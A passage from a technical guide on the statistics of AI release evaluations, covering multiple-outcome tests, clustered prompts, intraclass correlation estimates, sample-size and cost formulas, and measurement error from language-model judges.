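The conjunctive test had about 5.5 points more power than Bonferroni on average, but Owen and colleagues used the lower of the two outcomes' powers for Bonferroni. An "any" rule needs only one significant outcome. In the constructed example, the corrected tests have powers of 77% and 60%, so this method gives Bonferroni a power of 60%, while the chance that at least one test succeeds is about 91% if the results are independent. Bonferroni would have ranked higher if Owen and colleagues had used the chance of at least one success.

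These rankings compare the tests' power to establish different claims. A candidate might have a true safety gain of 10 points and a true capability loss of 6 points, twice the permitted loss. A developer could adapt the single weighted test to release decisions by adding the two z-scores, each measured from its limit, and dividing by √2. With the standard errors of the constructed example and independent results, this test would pass the candidate about 69% of the time, while the intersection-union test would pass it about 4 times in a million.

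The combined outcome has the same weakness. The disjunctive test is even less suitable because it detects changes in either direction, so it could give a significant result for a candidate that has become much worse on both criteria. A Bonferroni-adjusted "any" rule could pass a candidate on its safety gain alone. Of the five methods, only the conjunctive test requires evidence on both outcomes, as a release decision does.

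The conjunctive test needs a small change for release evaluations. The main comparison by Owen and colleagues uses two-sided tests against zero, so two harmful effects would count as significant. A developer should use one-sided tests and test capability against its margin rather than zero. The comparison also covers only continuous outcomes and separate groups of clusters, so its power figures would not apply directly to paired differences on the same prompts.

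### What the developer can claim after a pass

A pass supports each claim the developer tested. In the constructed example, the company can say the candidate is safer than the current model on the chosen population of tasks, and that any loss in task completion is smaller than 3 points. It cannot say that there is no loss. If the lower bound for task completion is also above zero, the company can claim an improvement without a further correction, because the same bound supports both statements.

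Secondary metrics, such as speed or cost, need more caution. With 20 independent secondary metrics and no true improvement on any of them, the chance that at least one shows a significant gain at the 2.5% level is about 40%, even when the release has passed the main criteria.

One solution is to list the secondary metrics in order of importance before the evaluation. After a pass, the developer tests the first at 2.5%, moves to the next only if that test succeeds, and stops at the first failure. No further correction is necessary, because any false claim of improvement requires a significant result on the first metric in the list that has not truly improved, and this happens at most 2.5% of the time. If the order is hard to decide, the developer can instead divide the 2.5% among the metrics, so that five metrics would each be tested at 0.5%.

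These rules apply to claims of improvement. If the candidate appears to leak private data more often on a secondary metric, the developer should investigate even if the difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for multiple testing.

When the candidate passes on safety but fails on capability, the developer may still want to announce that the candidate is safer. Allowing a separate announcement for each criterion at the 2.5% level creates an "any" rule, under which the chance of at least one false announcement can reach 5%. To keep that chance to at most 2.5%, the developer should decide before the evaluation to test each announcement at the 1.25% level. The release decision can still use 2.5% for each test. The developer can publish all other estimates with their confidence intervals, provided it does not present them as demonstrated improvements.

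## Identifying clusters and estimating their correlation

The 2.5% ceiling on false passes holds only if the standard error for each criterion accounts for clustering. To calculate that standard error, the developer has to decide which prompts belong to the same cluster and estimate how strongly results within a cluster are correlated.

### Which grouping counts as a cluster

Prompts that share a topic, length, language or author tend to have similar results. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that analysts cannot choose a grouping from correlation alone. In a study of wages, correlation would justify clustering by age group as easily as by state. They base the choice on how the researchers obtained the data. If the sample contains only some of the groups in the population, the standard error has to allow for the different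 groups that another sample would contain. Their other reason for clustering, the assignment of whole groups to one treatment, doesn't apply when both models answer every prompt.

A developer can apply this by imagining that its staff build a second test suite from the same specification. The cluster is the highest level at which the two suites would differ. Suppose the specification lists ten topics, such as email, calendars and payments, and asks for ten scenarios per topic and ten paraphrases of each scenario. The second suite would have the same topics but new scenarios, so the scenario is the cluster. If the developer had picked the ten topics at random from a list of 200, the second suite would have a different set of topics, and the topic would be the cluster. Clustering by topic also accounts for correlation within scenarios, because each scenario belongs to only one topic.

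Topics that the specification fixes are strata, not clusters. Differences between them add no sampling error as long as each topic keeps the same share of the suite. Clustering by topic as a precaution can make the standard error much too large. If the candidate's true safety gain varies between the ten topics with a standard deviation of 5 points, clustering by topic would turn this variation alone into a standard error of 5 ÷ √10 = 1.6 points, even though every version of the suite would contain the same ten topics.

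In an extreme example, Abadie and colleagues simulated a population of 10 million people in 100 clusters, with a treatment effect of +1 in half the clusters and −1 in the other half, and sampled 1% of the people at random. The clustered standard error was 0.100 and the ordinary one was 0.004. The ordinary one was correct because all 100 clusters appear in every such sample. If the 100 clusters had been a small sample from thousands, the analyst would have needed the clustered standard error.

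Prompts can also belong to two groupings that cross. Suppose each of the 100 scenarios in the constructed example appears once with each of the same ten pressure messages, such as a claim that the user's boss needs the work in five minutes. If a second suite would use different messages, the messages are a sample too. If 10% of the variance in the safety difference lies between scenarios and 2% between messages, the standard error is 2.39 points. An analyst who clusters only by scenario gets 1.67, because that leaves out the variance between messages, which is averaged over only ten of them.

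To account for both groupings, the analyst can add the variance clustered by scenario to the variance clustered by message, then subtract the variance clustered by their combination. Ten messages are too few to estimate the message-clustered variance well. The developer can avoid this problem by writing new messages for each scenario, or it can treat the ten messages as fixed and limit its claim to them.

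In a release decision, the developer wants to know about these two models, not models in general, so the models are not clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, treats its 20 models the same way. Its clusters are 225 short scenarios, each with 30 runs. Treating all 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small, because repeated runs at the least random setting gave nearly identical results.

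### Estimating the correlation

The usual estimator of the ICC comes from one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the variation between clusters with the variation inside them. For k clusters of m prompts each, the analyst calculates two mean squares:

B = m × Σ(cluster mean − overall mean)² ÷ (k − 1)

W = Σ(result − mean of its cluster)² ÷ (k × (m − 1))

W estimates the variance within clusters. Cluster means differ partly because the clusters truly differ and partly because each mean rests on only m prompts, so B estimates the within-cluster variance plus m times the between-cluster variance. Subtracting W from B and dividing by m leaves the between-cluster variance. As a share of the total variance, this is

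ICC = (B − W) ÷ (B + (m − 1) × W).

In the constructed example, a run of 1,000 prompts in 100 scenarios would typically give B = 0.280 and W = 0.133 for the safety difference. The ICC is then 0.147 ÷ (0.280 + 9 × 0.133), or 0.10. The clustered standard error can be calculated directly from B as √(0.280 ÷ 1,000), or 1.67 points.

If clusters differ in size, the analyst replaces m with (N − Σmⱼ² ÷ N) ÷ (k − 1), where N is the total number of prompts and mⱼ is the number in cluster j. For strata fixed by design, the analyst first subtracts each stratum's mean and replaces the k − 1 in B with the number of clusters minus the number of strata. The estimate is negative when cluster means vary less than chance would predict. This often happens in small pilots when the true ICC is near zero, but it doesn't prove the ICC is zero.

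### Why the paired difference needs its own estimate

How far the ICC of the paired difference departs from the ICC of a single model's scores depends on whether the two models find the same clusters hard. If the models have equal variances and equal ICCs, then

ICC of the difference = ICC of the scores × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − R),

where R is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same prompt, and r is the correlation between their true cluster averages. Take an ICC of 0.30 for the scores and R = 0.5. If both models find the same scenarios hard, so that r = 0.9, the ICC of the difference is only 0.06. If they find different scenarios hard and r = 0.3, it is 0.42.

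The simulation by Abadie and colleagues also shows that raw correlations can mislead. After accounting for the average effect, the correlation of outcomes within clusters was only 0.001. The clustered standard error was still 25 times the ordinary one because the effect varied so much between clusters.

Each criterion also needs its own ICC estimate. The constructed example has an ICC of 0.10 for safety and 0.05 for capability. If the developer used 0.05 for both, the standard error of the safety difference would be 1.46 points instead of 1.67. A measured safety gain of 3 points would then have a lower bound of +0.1 and pass, although the correct bound is −0.3.

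A developer can obtain these estimates from stored results. If the current model and its predecessor answered the same prompts, the developer can subtract one model's score from the other's on each prompt and apply the ANOVA formula to the differences. Several pairs of past releases are better than one, especially if they include a change in training similar to the candidate's.

### Published correlations

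Most published ICCs describe the scores of single models. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured them on GSM-Symbolic, which creates variants of school maths questions by changing details such as names and numbers in a template, and on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) studied Chatbot Arena, where people write prompts and choose between two models' answers.

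| Data | Cluster | Published result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiagnosticIQ* | Maintenance rule | ICC 0.872 to 0.914 | 30 models, about 44 questions per rule |
| GSM-Symbolic (Qiu) | Question template | ICC 0.74 | One model, 16 attempts per problem |
| SWE-bench Verified (Qiu) | Software repository | Median ICC 0.034 | 129 submissions, one attempt per task |
| Chatbot Arena (Lee) | User's prompt | Standard errors unchanged by clustering | Model pairs with at least 200 judgements |

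Questions from the same template are probably more correlated than tasks from the same repository because a model that can solve one variant of a maths question will usually solve the others, while two tasks from the same repository may share little beyond the code base. The ICC of 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic is also based on averages of 16 attempts, and averaging removes much of the random noise within a template. Single attempts would have a lower ICC.

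*DiagnosticIQ* probably overstates its ICC (0.896) and design effect (40). With that ICC and an accuracy of 75%, accuracy on individual rules would have a standard deviation of about 0.41, and models would get nearly everything right on most rules and nearly everything wrong on the rest. The reported standard deviation is 0.222, and only 18.8% of rules have an accuracy of at most 10% or at least 90%. The benchmark's own rule-level intervals are 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones, which implies a design effect of about 10. The ICC would then be about 0.2, and the effective sample size would be about 500 rather than 130.

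The published ICC probably measures the reliability of a rule's average score. The variance of those averages is 0.222² = 0.049, and the part due to chance is about 0.005. The ratio 0.049 ÷ (0.049 + 0.005) is 0.9. The design-effect formula needs the correlation between two individual questions, which is much lower.

*DiagnosticIQ* also gives a rare indication of how strongly paired differences correlate within clusters. Its comparison of the top two models has a t-statistic of 1.43 when questions are treated as independent and 0.66 when the rule is the unit of analysis. If the estimated difference was similar in both tests, the design effect for the difference is about 5 and the ICC is about 0.09, roughly half the corrected figure for single models.

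Lee found that allowing for clustering by prompt left standard errors practically unchanged, with a median ratio of 1.000, because over 99.9% of the clusters contained a single judgement. A cluster of one has a design effect of 1 whatever the ICC, so this result can't be used to estimate how closely repeated judgements on one prompt would agree. Clustering by prompt also doesn't test whether prompts on similar topics are correlated.

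### Predicting precision from a pilot

Qiu tested whether an ICC from earlier data can predict how much precision an evaluation loses by taking its problems from fewer sources. For GSM-Symbolic, he used 250 templates derived from 100 original questions at three levels of difficulty. A maths model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 20 variants of each template 64 times. Qiu then drew many simulated evaluations of 100 problems, with 16 attempts each, and recorded how much the average success rate per attempt (pass@1) varied between draws.

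To make the predictions, he estimated the ICC on 15 of the original questions and checked the result on the other 85, repeating this for 20 random splits. The table's ratios compare each design with 100 templates of one variant each. These ratios come from the held-out questions, while the second and last columns use all the questions.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Ratio from the simple formula | Ratio from the full formula | Measured ratio | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
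|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 1.99 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 2.77 | 3.49 | 3.52 | 51% |

The simple formula, the square root of the design effect, gave results 13% to 21% too low because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. In the 100 × 1 design, each draw took 40 of the 85 easiest templates and 30 of the 40 hardest. Two draws of that size share many templates, so their scores differ less than they would with an unlimited supply.

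The full formula corrects for this with two finite-population terms. It applies to a design that draws t of the T sources in a stratum and then V of the N problems in each source:

variance = Σ w² × [(1 − t/T) × b ÷ t + a ÷ (tV) + (1 − V/N) × c ÷ (tV)].

The sum runs over the strata, and w is the weight of each stratum in the score. The variance between sources is b, the variance between problems of the same source is c, and a is the noise left in a problem's score after averaging its attempts. If the sample includes every source, 1 − t/T is zero and differences between sources no longer contribute. Including every problem in each chosen source removes the last term in the same way. Where sources differ in size, the formula averages the last term over them.

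On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used ten randomly chosen submissions to predict results for the other 119, with 40 tasks per evaluation. Taking 20 tasks from each of two repositories was predicted to multiply the standard deviation by 1.27 compared with 40 random tasks, and the typical measured factor was 1.25. With five tasks from each of eight repositories, the predicted and measured factors were both 0.96. Only ten repositories have five or more tasks, so drawing eight of them covers nearly all the differences between repositories. Without the finite-population terms, the predictions were 25% to 35% too high.

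The corrections apply only when the target is a score on the existing pool. Suppose the developer in the constructed example owns a bank of 200 scenarios with ten prompts each and runs a random 100 of the scenarios. As an estimate for the whole bank, a measured safety gain of 3 points has a standard error of 1.18 points and a lower bound of +0.7. As an estimate for the wider population of tasks that customers bring, the same gain has a standard error of 1.67 points and a lower bound of −0.3. Running all 200 scenarios would remove the uncertainty about the bank but only reduce the uncertainty about the wider population. Release decisions concern future use, so the developer should normally leave the corrections out.

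### Intervals, pilot size and leakage

An ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in every GSM-Symbolic design, although the true spread more than tripled across the designs. With ten templates, the interval contained the correct score only about half the time. Qiu widened it by the ratio from the simple formula, which raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the designs with several variants per template. He used the simple formula because it and the ordinary standard error both assume an unlimited pool. With ten templates, the ordinary standard error was about 3.4 points, and multiplying it by the ratio of 2.77 gave 9.4 points, close to the true 9.2. Resampling whole templates from the evaluation itself gave only 85% coverage, because ten templates give little information about how much templates vary.

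Larger pilots gave more accurate predictions. With six original questions, 90% of the errors for the ten-template design lay between −38% and +20%. With 15 questions the range was −11% to +16%, and 24 questions were hardly better. Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources and several problems from each. On SWE-bench, three earlier submissions were nearly as good as ten, but those submissions had attempted the same 500 tasks, so this test did not require predictions for new tasks.

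The GSM-Symbolic pilot needed 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 calls of a single evaluation. A pilot of this size is worthwhile only if the developer uses the ICC estimate in several evaluations. A developer that stores its results can estimate the ICC from past release evaluations instead of running a separate pilot.

A pilot and the evaluation that tests it should not share sources. Qiu first split the templates within each difficulty level, which left most of the pilot's original questions in the held-out data at another level. After he split by original question, the pass@1 predictions barely changed, but the results for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, got worse. The estimated ICC fell from 0.42 to 0.28, and coverage with ten templates fell from 80% to 76%. Some of this fall may be due to the new pilot having only 15 distinct questions instead of about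 35. A developer with easy and hard versions of one mailbox scenario should keep both on the same side of the split.

Even with 24 questions in the pilot, the correction failed for pass@16, and coverage with ten templates was 82%. Estimates of the ICC for pass@16 ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 across splits, perhaps because a pilot with four variants per template contains too little information about this kind of score. A safety criterion that counts a prompt as failed if any of 16 runs is unsafe has the same structure, so a developer shouldn't apply an ICC from single runs to it.

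Qiu used MATH-500, a set of competition problems, to show that an ICC can predict the spread of scores accurately without proving that problems share sources. The problems have no source labels, so he grouped them into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each simulated evaluation took all the problems from 12 of these groups, the ICC of 0.40 predicted the spread fairly well (3.14 against a measured 2.87), and widening the intervals raised coverage from 58% to 95%. When he held the mix of subjects and difficulties fixed, ordinary intervals covered the correct score 99% of the time, which showed that the ICC had measured the changing mix. Difficulty also explains much of the correlation in SWE-bench, since removing its effect lowers the median ICC from 0.034 to 0.012.

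An ICC estimated from one model may not suit another. Among the SWE-bench submissions, 90% had ICCs between 0.007 and 0.073, and the GSM-Symbolic results come from one small model. Qiu did not test paired differences, so his method of planning from earlier results applies to release decisions better than his estimates do.

### Test suites without cluster labels

Many suites, especially those assembled from public prompts, have no record of which prompts share a source. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) recovered clusters from the text of the prompts. They used a small language model to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. They first measured how clumped the embeddings were with the Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and near 1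 for tight clusters. Across 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, it ranged from 0.609 for copyright prompts in HarmBench, a safety test, to 0.896 for world history questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

The method then merges the most similar prompts into clusters and assumes that all prompts in a cluster have the same success rate. It considers many possible numbers of clusters and gives more weight to those that better explain the model's results. On four sets of attack prompts and two models with 2.8 billion parameters, counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Predictions were mostly similar to those from human labels.

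The resulting intervals are less useful for a release decision because they leave out the chance that another suite would contain different clusters. On one set of attack prompts, the ordinary interval for a success rate ran from 0.22 to 0.40, and the corrected one from 0.24 to 0.28. A correction for clustering normally widens the interval, but this method estimates the average success rate of the clusters already in the suite, which 25 runs of every prompt measure precisely. The developer can use embeddings to group the prompts, then calculate the ICC and standard error from the paired differences in the usual way.

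Similar text also doesn't guarantee similar results. Two requests to tidy a mailbox may differ only in whether the user has allowed the agent to delete messages, and a model may handle one well and the other badly. Conversely, two prompts with no words in common may contain the same trap. A person should check a sample of the clusters for unrelated prompts in one cluster and for variants of a scenario in separate clusters.

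The method also lets a model's results influence the number of clusters. This is reasonable when describing a benchmark, but risky in a release decision. A developer who tries several groupings after seeing the scores can choose the one with the smallest standard error and so turn a fail into a pass. The developer should fix the grouping before running the candidate, using only the prompts' text and origin and the results of earlier models. If two groupings seem equally defensible, the plan can require the candidate to pass under both.

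### Planning with a range of correlations

Even a correctly designed pilot estimates the ICC imprecisely. For k clusters of m prompts, an approximate standard error of the estimate is

(1 − ICC) × (1 + (m − 1) × ICC) × √(2 ÷ (m × (m − 1) × (k − 1))).

With an ICC of 0.10 and 20 scenarios of ten prompts each, the standard error of the estimated ICC is 0.06, so a 95% range runs from about 0 to 0.21. With 100 scenarios, it runs from 0.05 to 0.15. The standard error is an approximation that assumes normally distributed data. Paired differences that are mostly zero, as in the constructed example, can make the estimate even less certain.

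The developer should therefore plan with several values. The table shows the safety test of the constructed example with 1,000 prompts in 100 scenarios.

| ICC of the safety difference | Effective sample size | Standard error | Chance that a candidate with a 5-point gain passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.21 points | 98% |
| 0.05 | 690 | 1.46 points | 93% |
| 0.10 | 526 | 1.67 points | 85% |
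| 0.20 | 357 | 2.03 points | 69% |

A pilot of 20 scenarios could not rule out any row of this table. If 69% is too low, the developer can plan for an ICC of 0.20 or add scenarios to the pilot before fixing the size of the evaluation. The planning value isn't used in the final test, because the analyst recalculates the standard error from the candidate's own results.

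## Choosing the number of clusters and prompts for one criterion

With 1,000 prompts in 100 scenarios, the good candidate in the constructed example passes the safety test 85% of the time and the capability test 70% of the time. A developer still planning the test suite can instead start from the power it wants and calculate the number of prompts needed. A common target is 80% power. Each criterion needs its own calculation.

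### Deriving the formula

A candidate passes when its measured result is at least 1.96 standard errors above the null value, which is zero for safety and −3 points for capability. The measured result is no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value 80% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, the candidate therefore needs a true value 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors above the null value.

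For clustered prompts, the squared standard error is the variance times the design effect, divided by the number of prompts n. Setting the distance from the null value equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = (z for the level + z for the power)² × variance × design effect ÷ distance².

The squared term is 7.85 here. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) gives nearly the same formula but doubles the variance, because a trial with two separate groups of patients has sampling error from both. The variance of a paired difference already includes the variation from both models, so the developer should not double it.

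On safety, the distance is the expected gain of 5 points:

7.85 × 0.1475 ÷ 0.05² = 463 independent prompts.

The design effect of 1.9 raises this to 880 prompts, or 88 scenarios of 10.

On capability, the null value is −3 points, so the distance is the true change plus the margin. If the candidate is exactly as good as the current model, the distance is 0 + 3 = 3 points:

7.85 × 0.10 ÷ 0.03² = 872 independent prompts.

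With a design effect of 1.45, this becomes 1,265 prompts, which rounds up to 127 scenarios of 10 prompts each. Capability needs more prompts than safety because the distance is shorter, even though the capability differences vary less. A suite of 127 scenarios would give 92% power on safety and 80% on capability, but less than 80% power for passing both.

Small changes in the assumed effect can greatly change the number of scenarios needed, because the formula squares the distance. If the candidate has lost 1 point of capability, the distance shrinks to 2 points and the developer needs 285 scenarios. If it has gained 1 point, 72 are enough. Halving the assumed safety gain to 2.5 points raises the requirement from 88 scenarios to 357. Requiring the lower bound on the safety gain to be at least 2 points would raise it from 88 to 245, because the distance falls from 5 points to 3. A developer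 who assumes a capability gain to save money will probably use too few scenarios.

If the suite already exists, the developer can reverse the formula to calculate the smallest distance the suite can detect with 80% power, which is 2.80 standard errors. For the suite of 1,000 prompts, this is 4.7 points on safety and 3.4 on capability. The capability figure is larger than the 3-point margin, so the suite is too small for the capability test.

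### Testing the formula, and a common error

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) checked the sample-size formula for independent prompts on stored answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. For each of three pairs of models, he calculated the required number of questions, drew 1,000 random samples of that size and ran a paired test on each. The tests detected the difference in 80% to 83% of samples, close to the 80% target. With a fifth fewer questions, they detected it in about 70%. The simulations treated the measured gap between the models as the true gap, so they support the formula but not anyone's guess about the size of a future candidate's gap.

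Pairing also saved many questions. Across 40 comparisons, the paired design typically needed less than half as many as a formula for separate samples.

Kotawala also describes a shortcut that gives about half the required number of questions. A developer takes a sample size from a calculator for unpaired data and multiplies it by 1 minus the correlation between the two models' scores. In his example, one model answers 65% of questions correctly, the other answers 60%, and the correlation is 0.30. The shortcut starts from 736 questions and gives 515, but the correct paired sample size is 1,028. The error arises because the 736 figure includes the sampling error of only one model. Two separate samples would need about 1,470 questions each, and multiplying 1,470 by 0.7 gives almost exactly the correct size.

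He attributes the figure 736 to a standard textbook formula, the program G\*Power and the R package pwr. The attribution to pwr appears to be wrong, because the package's function for comparing two proportions calculates the size of each group and should return about 1,470. An evaluation with half the prompts it needs has about 51% power instead of 80%. The developer can avoid the problem with any tool by using the variance of the paired difference directly.

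### Why prompts cannot replace scenarios

Dividing the required number of prompts by the m prompts in each scenario gives the number of scenarios:

scenarios = independent prompts × (ICC + (1 − ICC) ÷ m).

Adding prompts to each scenario reduces only the second term in the brackets. Even with unlimited prompts per scenario, safety would need 463 × 0.10 = 46.3 scenarios, rounded up to 47, and capability would need 872 × 0.05 = 43.6, rounded up to 44.

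| Prompts per scenario | Safety: scenarios | Safety: prompts | Capability: scenarios | Capability: prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 464 | 464 | 873 | 873 |
| 5 | 130 | 650 | 210 | 1,050 |
| 10 | 88 | 880 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 20 | 68 | 1,360 | 86 | 1,720 |
| 50 | 55 | 2,750 | 61 | 3,050 |
| Unlimited | 47 | – | 44 | – |

Adding prompts about a shared mailbox gives a more precise estimate of how much safer the candidate is with shared mailboxes, but those prompts don't measure whether it is also safer with calendars or payments. If the developer has only 20 scenarios, the power on the safety criterion cannot exceed about 45%, however many prompts each scenario contains.

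The same limit applies to therapists in clinical trials. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* (Candel and van Breukelen, 2026) describes a planned trial in which patients of the same therapist tend to have similar results. The trial would need at least 15 therapists for 80% power, even if each could treat an unlimited number of patients.

Kotawala found a similar problem in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject. The models ranked fourth and fifth differed by 6.6 points, a gap that 432 independent questions could detect with 80% power. But the gap varied between subjects. The ICC of the paired difference was only 0.036, yet it produced a design effect of 31.5 and raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains. For the models ranked fifth and sixth, the requirement rose from 5,786 to 39,009.

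The additional questions would have to come from new subjects. For the first pair, 432 × 0.036 is 15.6, so 80% power would take at least 16 subjects, no matter how many questions were added to the existing 14. The measured gap was about 2.6 clustered standard errors from zero, which exceeds the 1.96 needed for statistical significance but falls short of the 2.80 needed for 80% power.

An ICC estimated from only 14 subjects is uncertain. When Kotawala resampled the subjects, the middle 90% of requirements for the first pair ran from 7,546 to 17,672 questions, and the requirement exceeded the size of the benchmark in only 55% of resamples. The requirement also depends on how the questions are grouped. Of the nine adjacent pairs of models in the top ten, four had too few questions when he treated questions as independent, six when he clustered by subject, and all nine when he clustered by difficulty.

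If a second version of MMLU-Pro would cover the same 14 subjects, those subjects are strata rather than clusters, and the original figure of 432 is roughly right. The larger figure applies if the claim is about academic subjects in general.

### Balancing the costs

For capability, 10 prompts per scenario require 127 scenarios and 1,270 prompts, while 20 prompts per scenario require 86 scenarios and 1,720 prompts. The second design uses 41 fewer scenarios but 450 more prompts, so it is cheaper only if a scenario costs more than about 11 times as much as a prompt.

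Scenarios can easily cost that much. An agent scenario may need a simulated mailbox, a set of files and a reviewer to check that the task makes sense. A further prompt needs only new wording, a run of each model and a grade for each answer. If a scenario costs c and each prompt costs s, the total cost is the number of scenarios × (c + m × s). It is lowest when

m = √((c ÷ s) × (1 − ICC) ÷ ICC).

Rutterford and colleagues give an equivalent formula. When the ICC is higher, smaller clusters are better because each further prompt in a scenario adds less information. If new scenarios take no extra time or money, the best design has one prompt per scenario.

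If a scenario costs $100 and a prompt costs $10, the cheapest cluster size is about 9 or 10 prompts for safety and 14 for capability. For capability, the total costs are:

- 5 prompts per scenario: $31,500
- 10 prompts: $25,400
- 14 prompts: $24,720
- 20 prompts: $25,800
- 50 prompts: $36,600

Any size between 10 and 20 costs within 5% of the minimum, so rough cost estimates are good enough. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* reports a similar pattern for repeated measurements on patients. In its example, a patient costs 60 and a measurement costs 10. The formula gives 3.74 measurements per patient. The total cost is 8,400 with four measurements per patient, 8,640 with three, and 12,180 with one.

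The ICC is usually less certain than the costs. Candel and van Breukelen recommend planning for the highest plausible ICC, which guarantees at least the target power at any lower value, but they acknowledge that planning for an unlikely worst case can be expensive. If the ICC for safety could be as high as 0.20, the developer would need 130 scenarios of 10 instead of 88. If it turned out to be 0.10, the power would be about 93%, and the developer would have paid for more scenarios than it needed.

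### Unequal scenarios and small samples

These calculations assume that every scenario has the same number of prompts. When sizes vary and each prompt has equal weight, the design effect becomes

1 + ((1 + CV²) × average size − 1) × ICC,

where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scenario sizes divided by their average. Rutterford and colleagues consider the adjustment unnecessary when the CV is below 0.23.

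Variation in scenario size matters much more in the earlier example, where 80 scenarios have 5 prompts each and 20 have 30 each. The average is still 10 prompts per scenario, but the CV is 1. With this mix of sizes, the safety criterion would need 135 scenarios instead of 88, and the capability criterion would need 171 instead of 127.

If each scenario has equal weight, the developer can use the original formula but replace m with the harmonic mean of the scenario sizes (the number of scenarios divided by the sum of 1 ÷ size). The harmonic mean in this example is 6, so safety needs 116 scenarios and capability needs 182. Equal weighting helps on safety because it stops a few large scenarios from dominating the average. It slightly hurts on capability, where more of the variance lies within scenarios and the small ones give noisy averages.

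For CVs of up to 0.6, Candel and van Breukelen suggest adding 11% more clusters. Their rule assumes a statistical model that gives more weight to clusters with more precise averages. In a release evaluation, the weights should depend on what the average is meant to represent, so 11% may not be enough. If every prompt has equal weight and the CV is 0.6, the safety criterion would need about 19% more scenarios.

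The formula also treats the standard error as known, but the analyst estimates it from the scenarios. The correct multipliers come from the t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of scenarios minus one. With 88 scenarios, 1.96 becomes 1.99, and with 14 it becomes 2.16. Because the multipliers depend on the number of scenarios, the developer repeats the calculation until that number stops changing, which gives 90 scenarios for safety and 129 for capability. Rutterford and colleagues describe a shortcut for matched pairs, adding two clusters, which gives the same answers here.

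Two more scenarios hardly matter in a suite of this size, but they would be a large addition to a suite of ten. The t correction also doesn't solve the problem of very rare failures, for which the normal approximation can be inaccurate.

### Several responses to each prompt

A developer can also run each prompt several times and average the scores, which reduces only the run-to-run part of the variance. Miller's sample-size formula accounts for this by dividing each model's run-to-run variance by its number of responses per prompt.

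Suppose 10% of the variance in the safety difference lies between scenarios, 40% between prompts in the same scenario and 50% between runs of the same prompt. With K responses from each model to each prompt, the developer needs

scenarios = 463 × (0.10 + 0.40 ÷ m + 0.50 ÷ (m × K)).

| Prompts per scenario | Responses per prompt from each model | Scenarios needed | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
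| 10 | 1 | 88 | 880 |
| 10 | 2 | 77 | 1,540 |
| 10 | 5 | 70 | 3,500 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 65 | – |
| 20 | 1 | 68 | 1,360 |

Twenty different prompts with one response each are better than ten prompts with two responses each, because new prompts reduce the error from both prompt-to-prompt and run-to-run variation. Repeated responses make more sense when prompts are cheap to run but expensive to write, for example because each one needs a medical expert. The developer can estimate how much of the variation is run-to-run by running an earlier release several times on the same prompts. The final analysis averages the responses to each prompt, so that each prompt counts once.

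Miller advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are) to remove run-to-run noise, unless the developer wants to study the model at the lower temperature. He gives the example of a true/false test on which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each question's chance becomes either 0 or 1. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single response stays the same, but repeated responses can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, and customers don't use the agent at the lower temperature.

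### Several ratings of each response

Many developers use another language model as a judge to decide whether a response was safe or complete. The judge may rate the same response differently between runs, so a developer might have it rate each response ten times. Repeating the ratings helps only if the judge's errors differ from one rating to the next.

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) measured how strongly a judge's repeated ratings of the same response were correlated. Seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether responses to reasoning questions agreed with the reference answers. Each model rated 150 human-labelled responses from the benchmark VerifyBench ten times under each of three sets of instructions. Among responses with the same human label, the correlation between two ratings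 of one response was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten ratings were therefore worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

This follows from the design effect, with the response as the cluster and the ratings as its members. As the number of ratings grows, the effective number approaches 1 ÷ ICC. For one 20-billion-parameter judge, the ICC was 0.80, so even unlimited ratings would be worth only about 1.24 independent ones. Ten ratings would cost ten times as much as one but reduce the variance of the judge's rating errors by only about 18%. On a harder set of questions, the limit was higher for some judges, but never above 3.13. These limits are extrapolated from ten ratings, and judges may behave differently when grading an agent's safety.

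Repeated ratings also do little about a judge that makes the same mistake each time. If the judge has the same error rates for both models, then

measured difference = true difference × (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate).

The two error rates added up to 0.11 for the 20-billion-parameter judge and 0.44 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, a true safety gain of 5 points would appear as 2.8 points. Even if the variance stayed the same, the developer would need about three times as many scenarios to detect it.

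On capability, the same judge would make a true loss of 3 points look like a loss of 1.7. With 127 scenarios and an unchanged standard error, a candidate with that loss would pass about 23% of the time instead of 2.5%. Adding scenarios would make the candidate even more likely to pass, because the evaluation would measure the understated loss more precisely.

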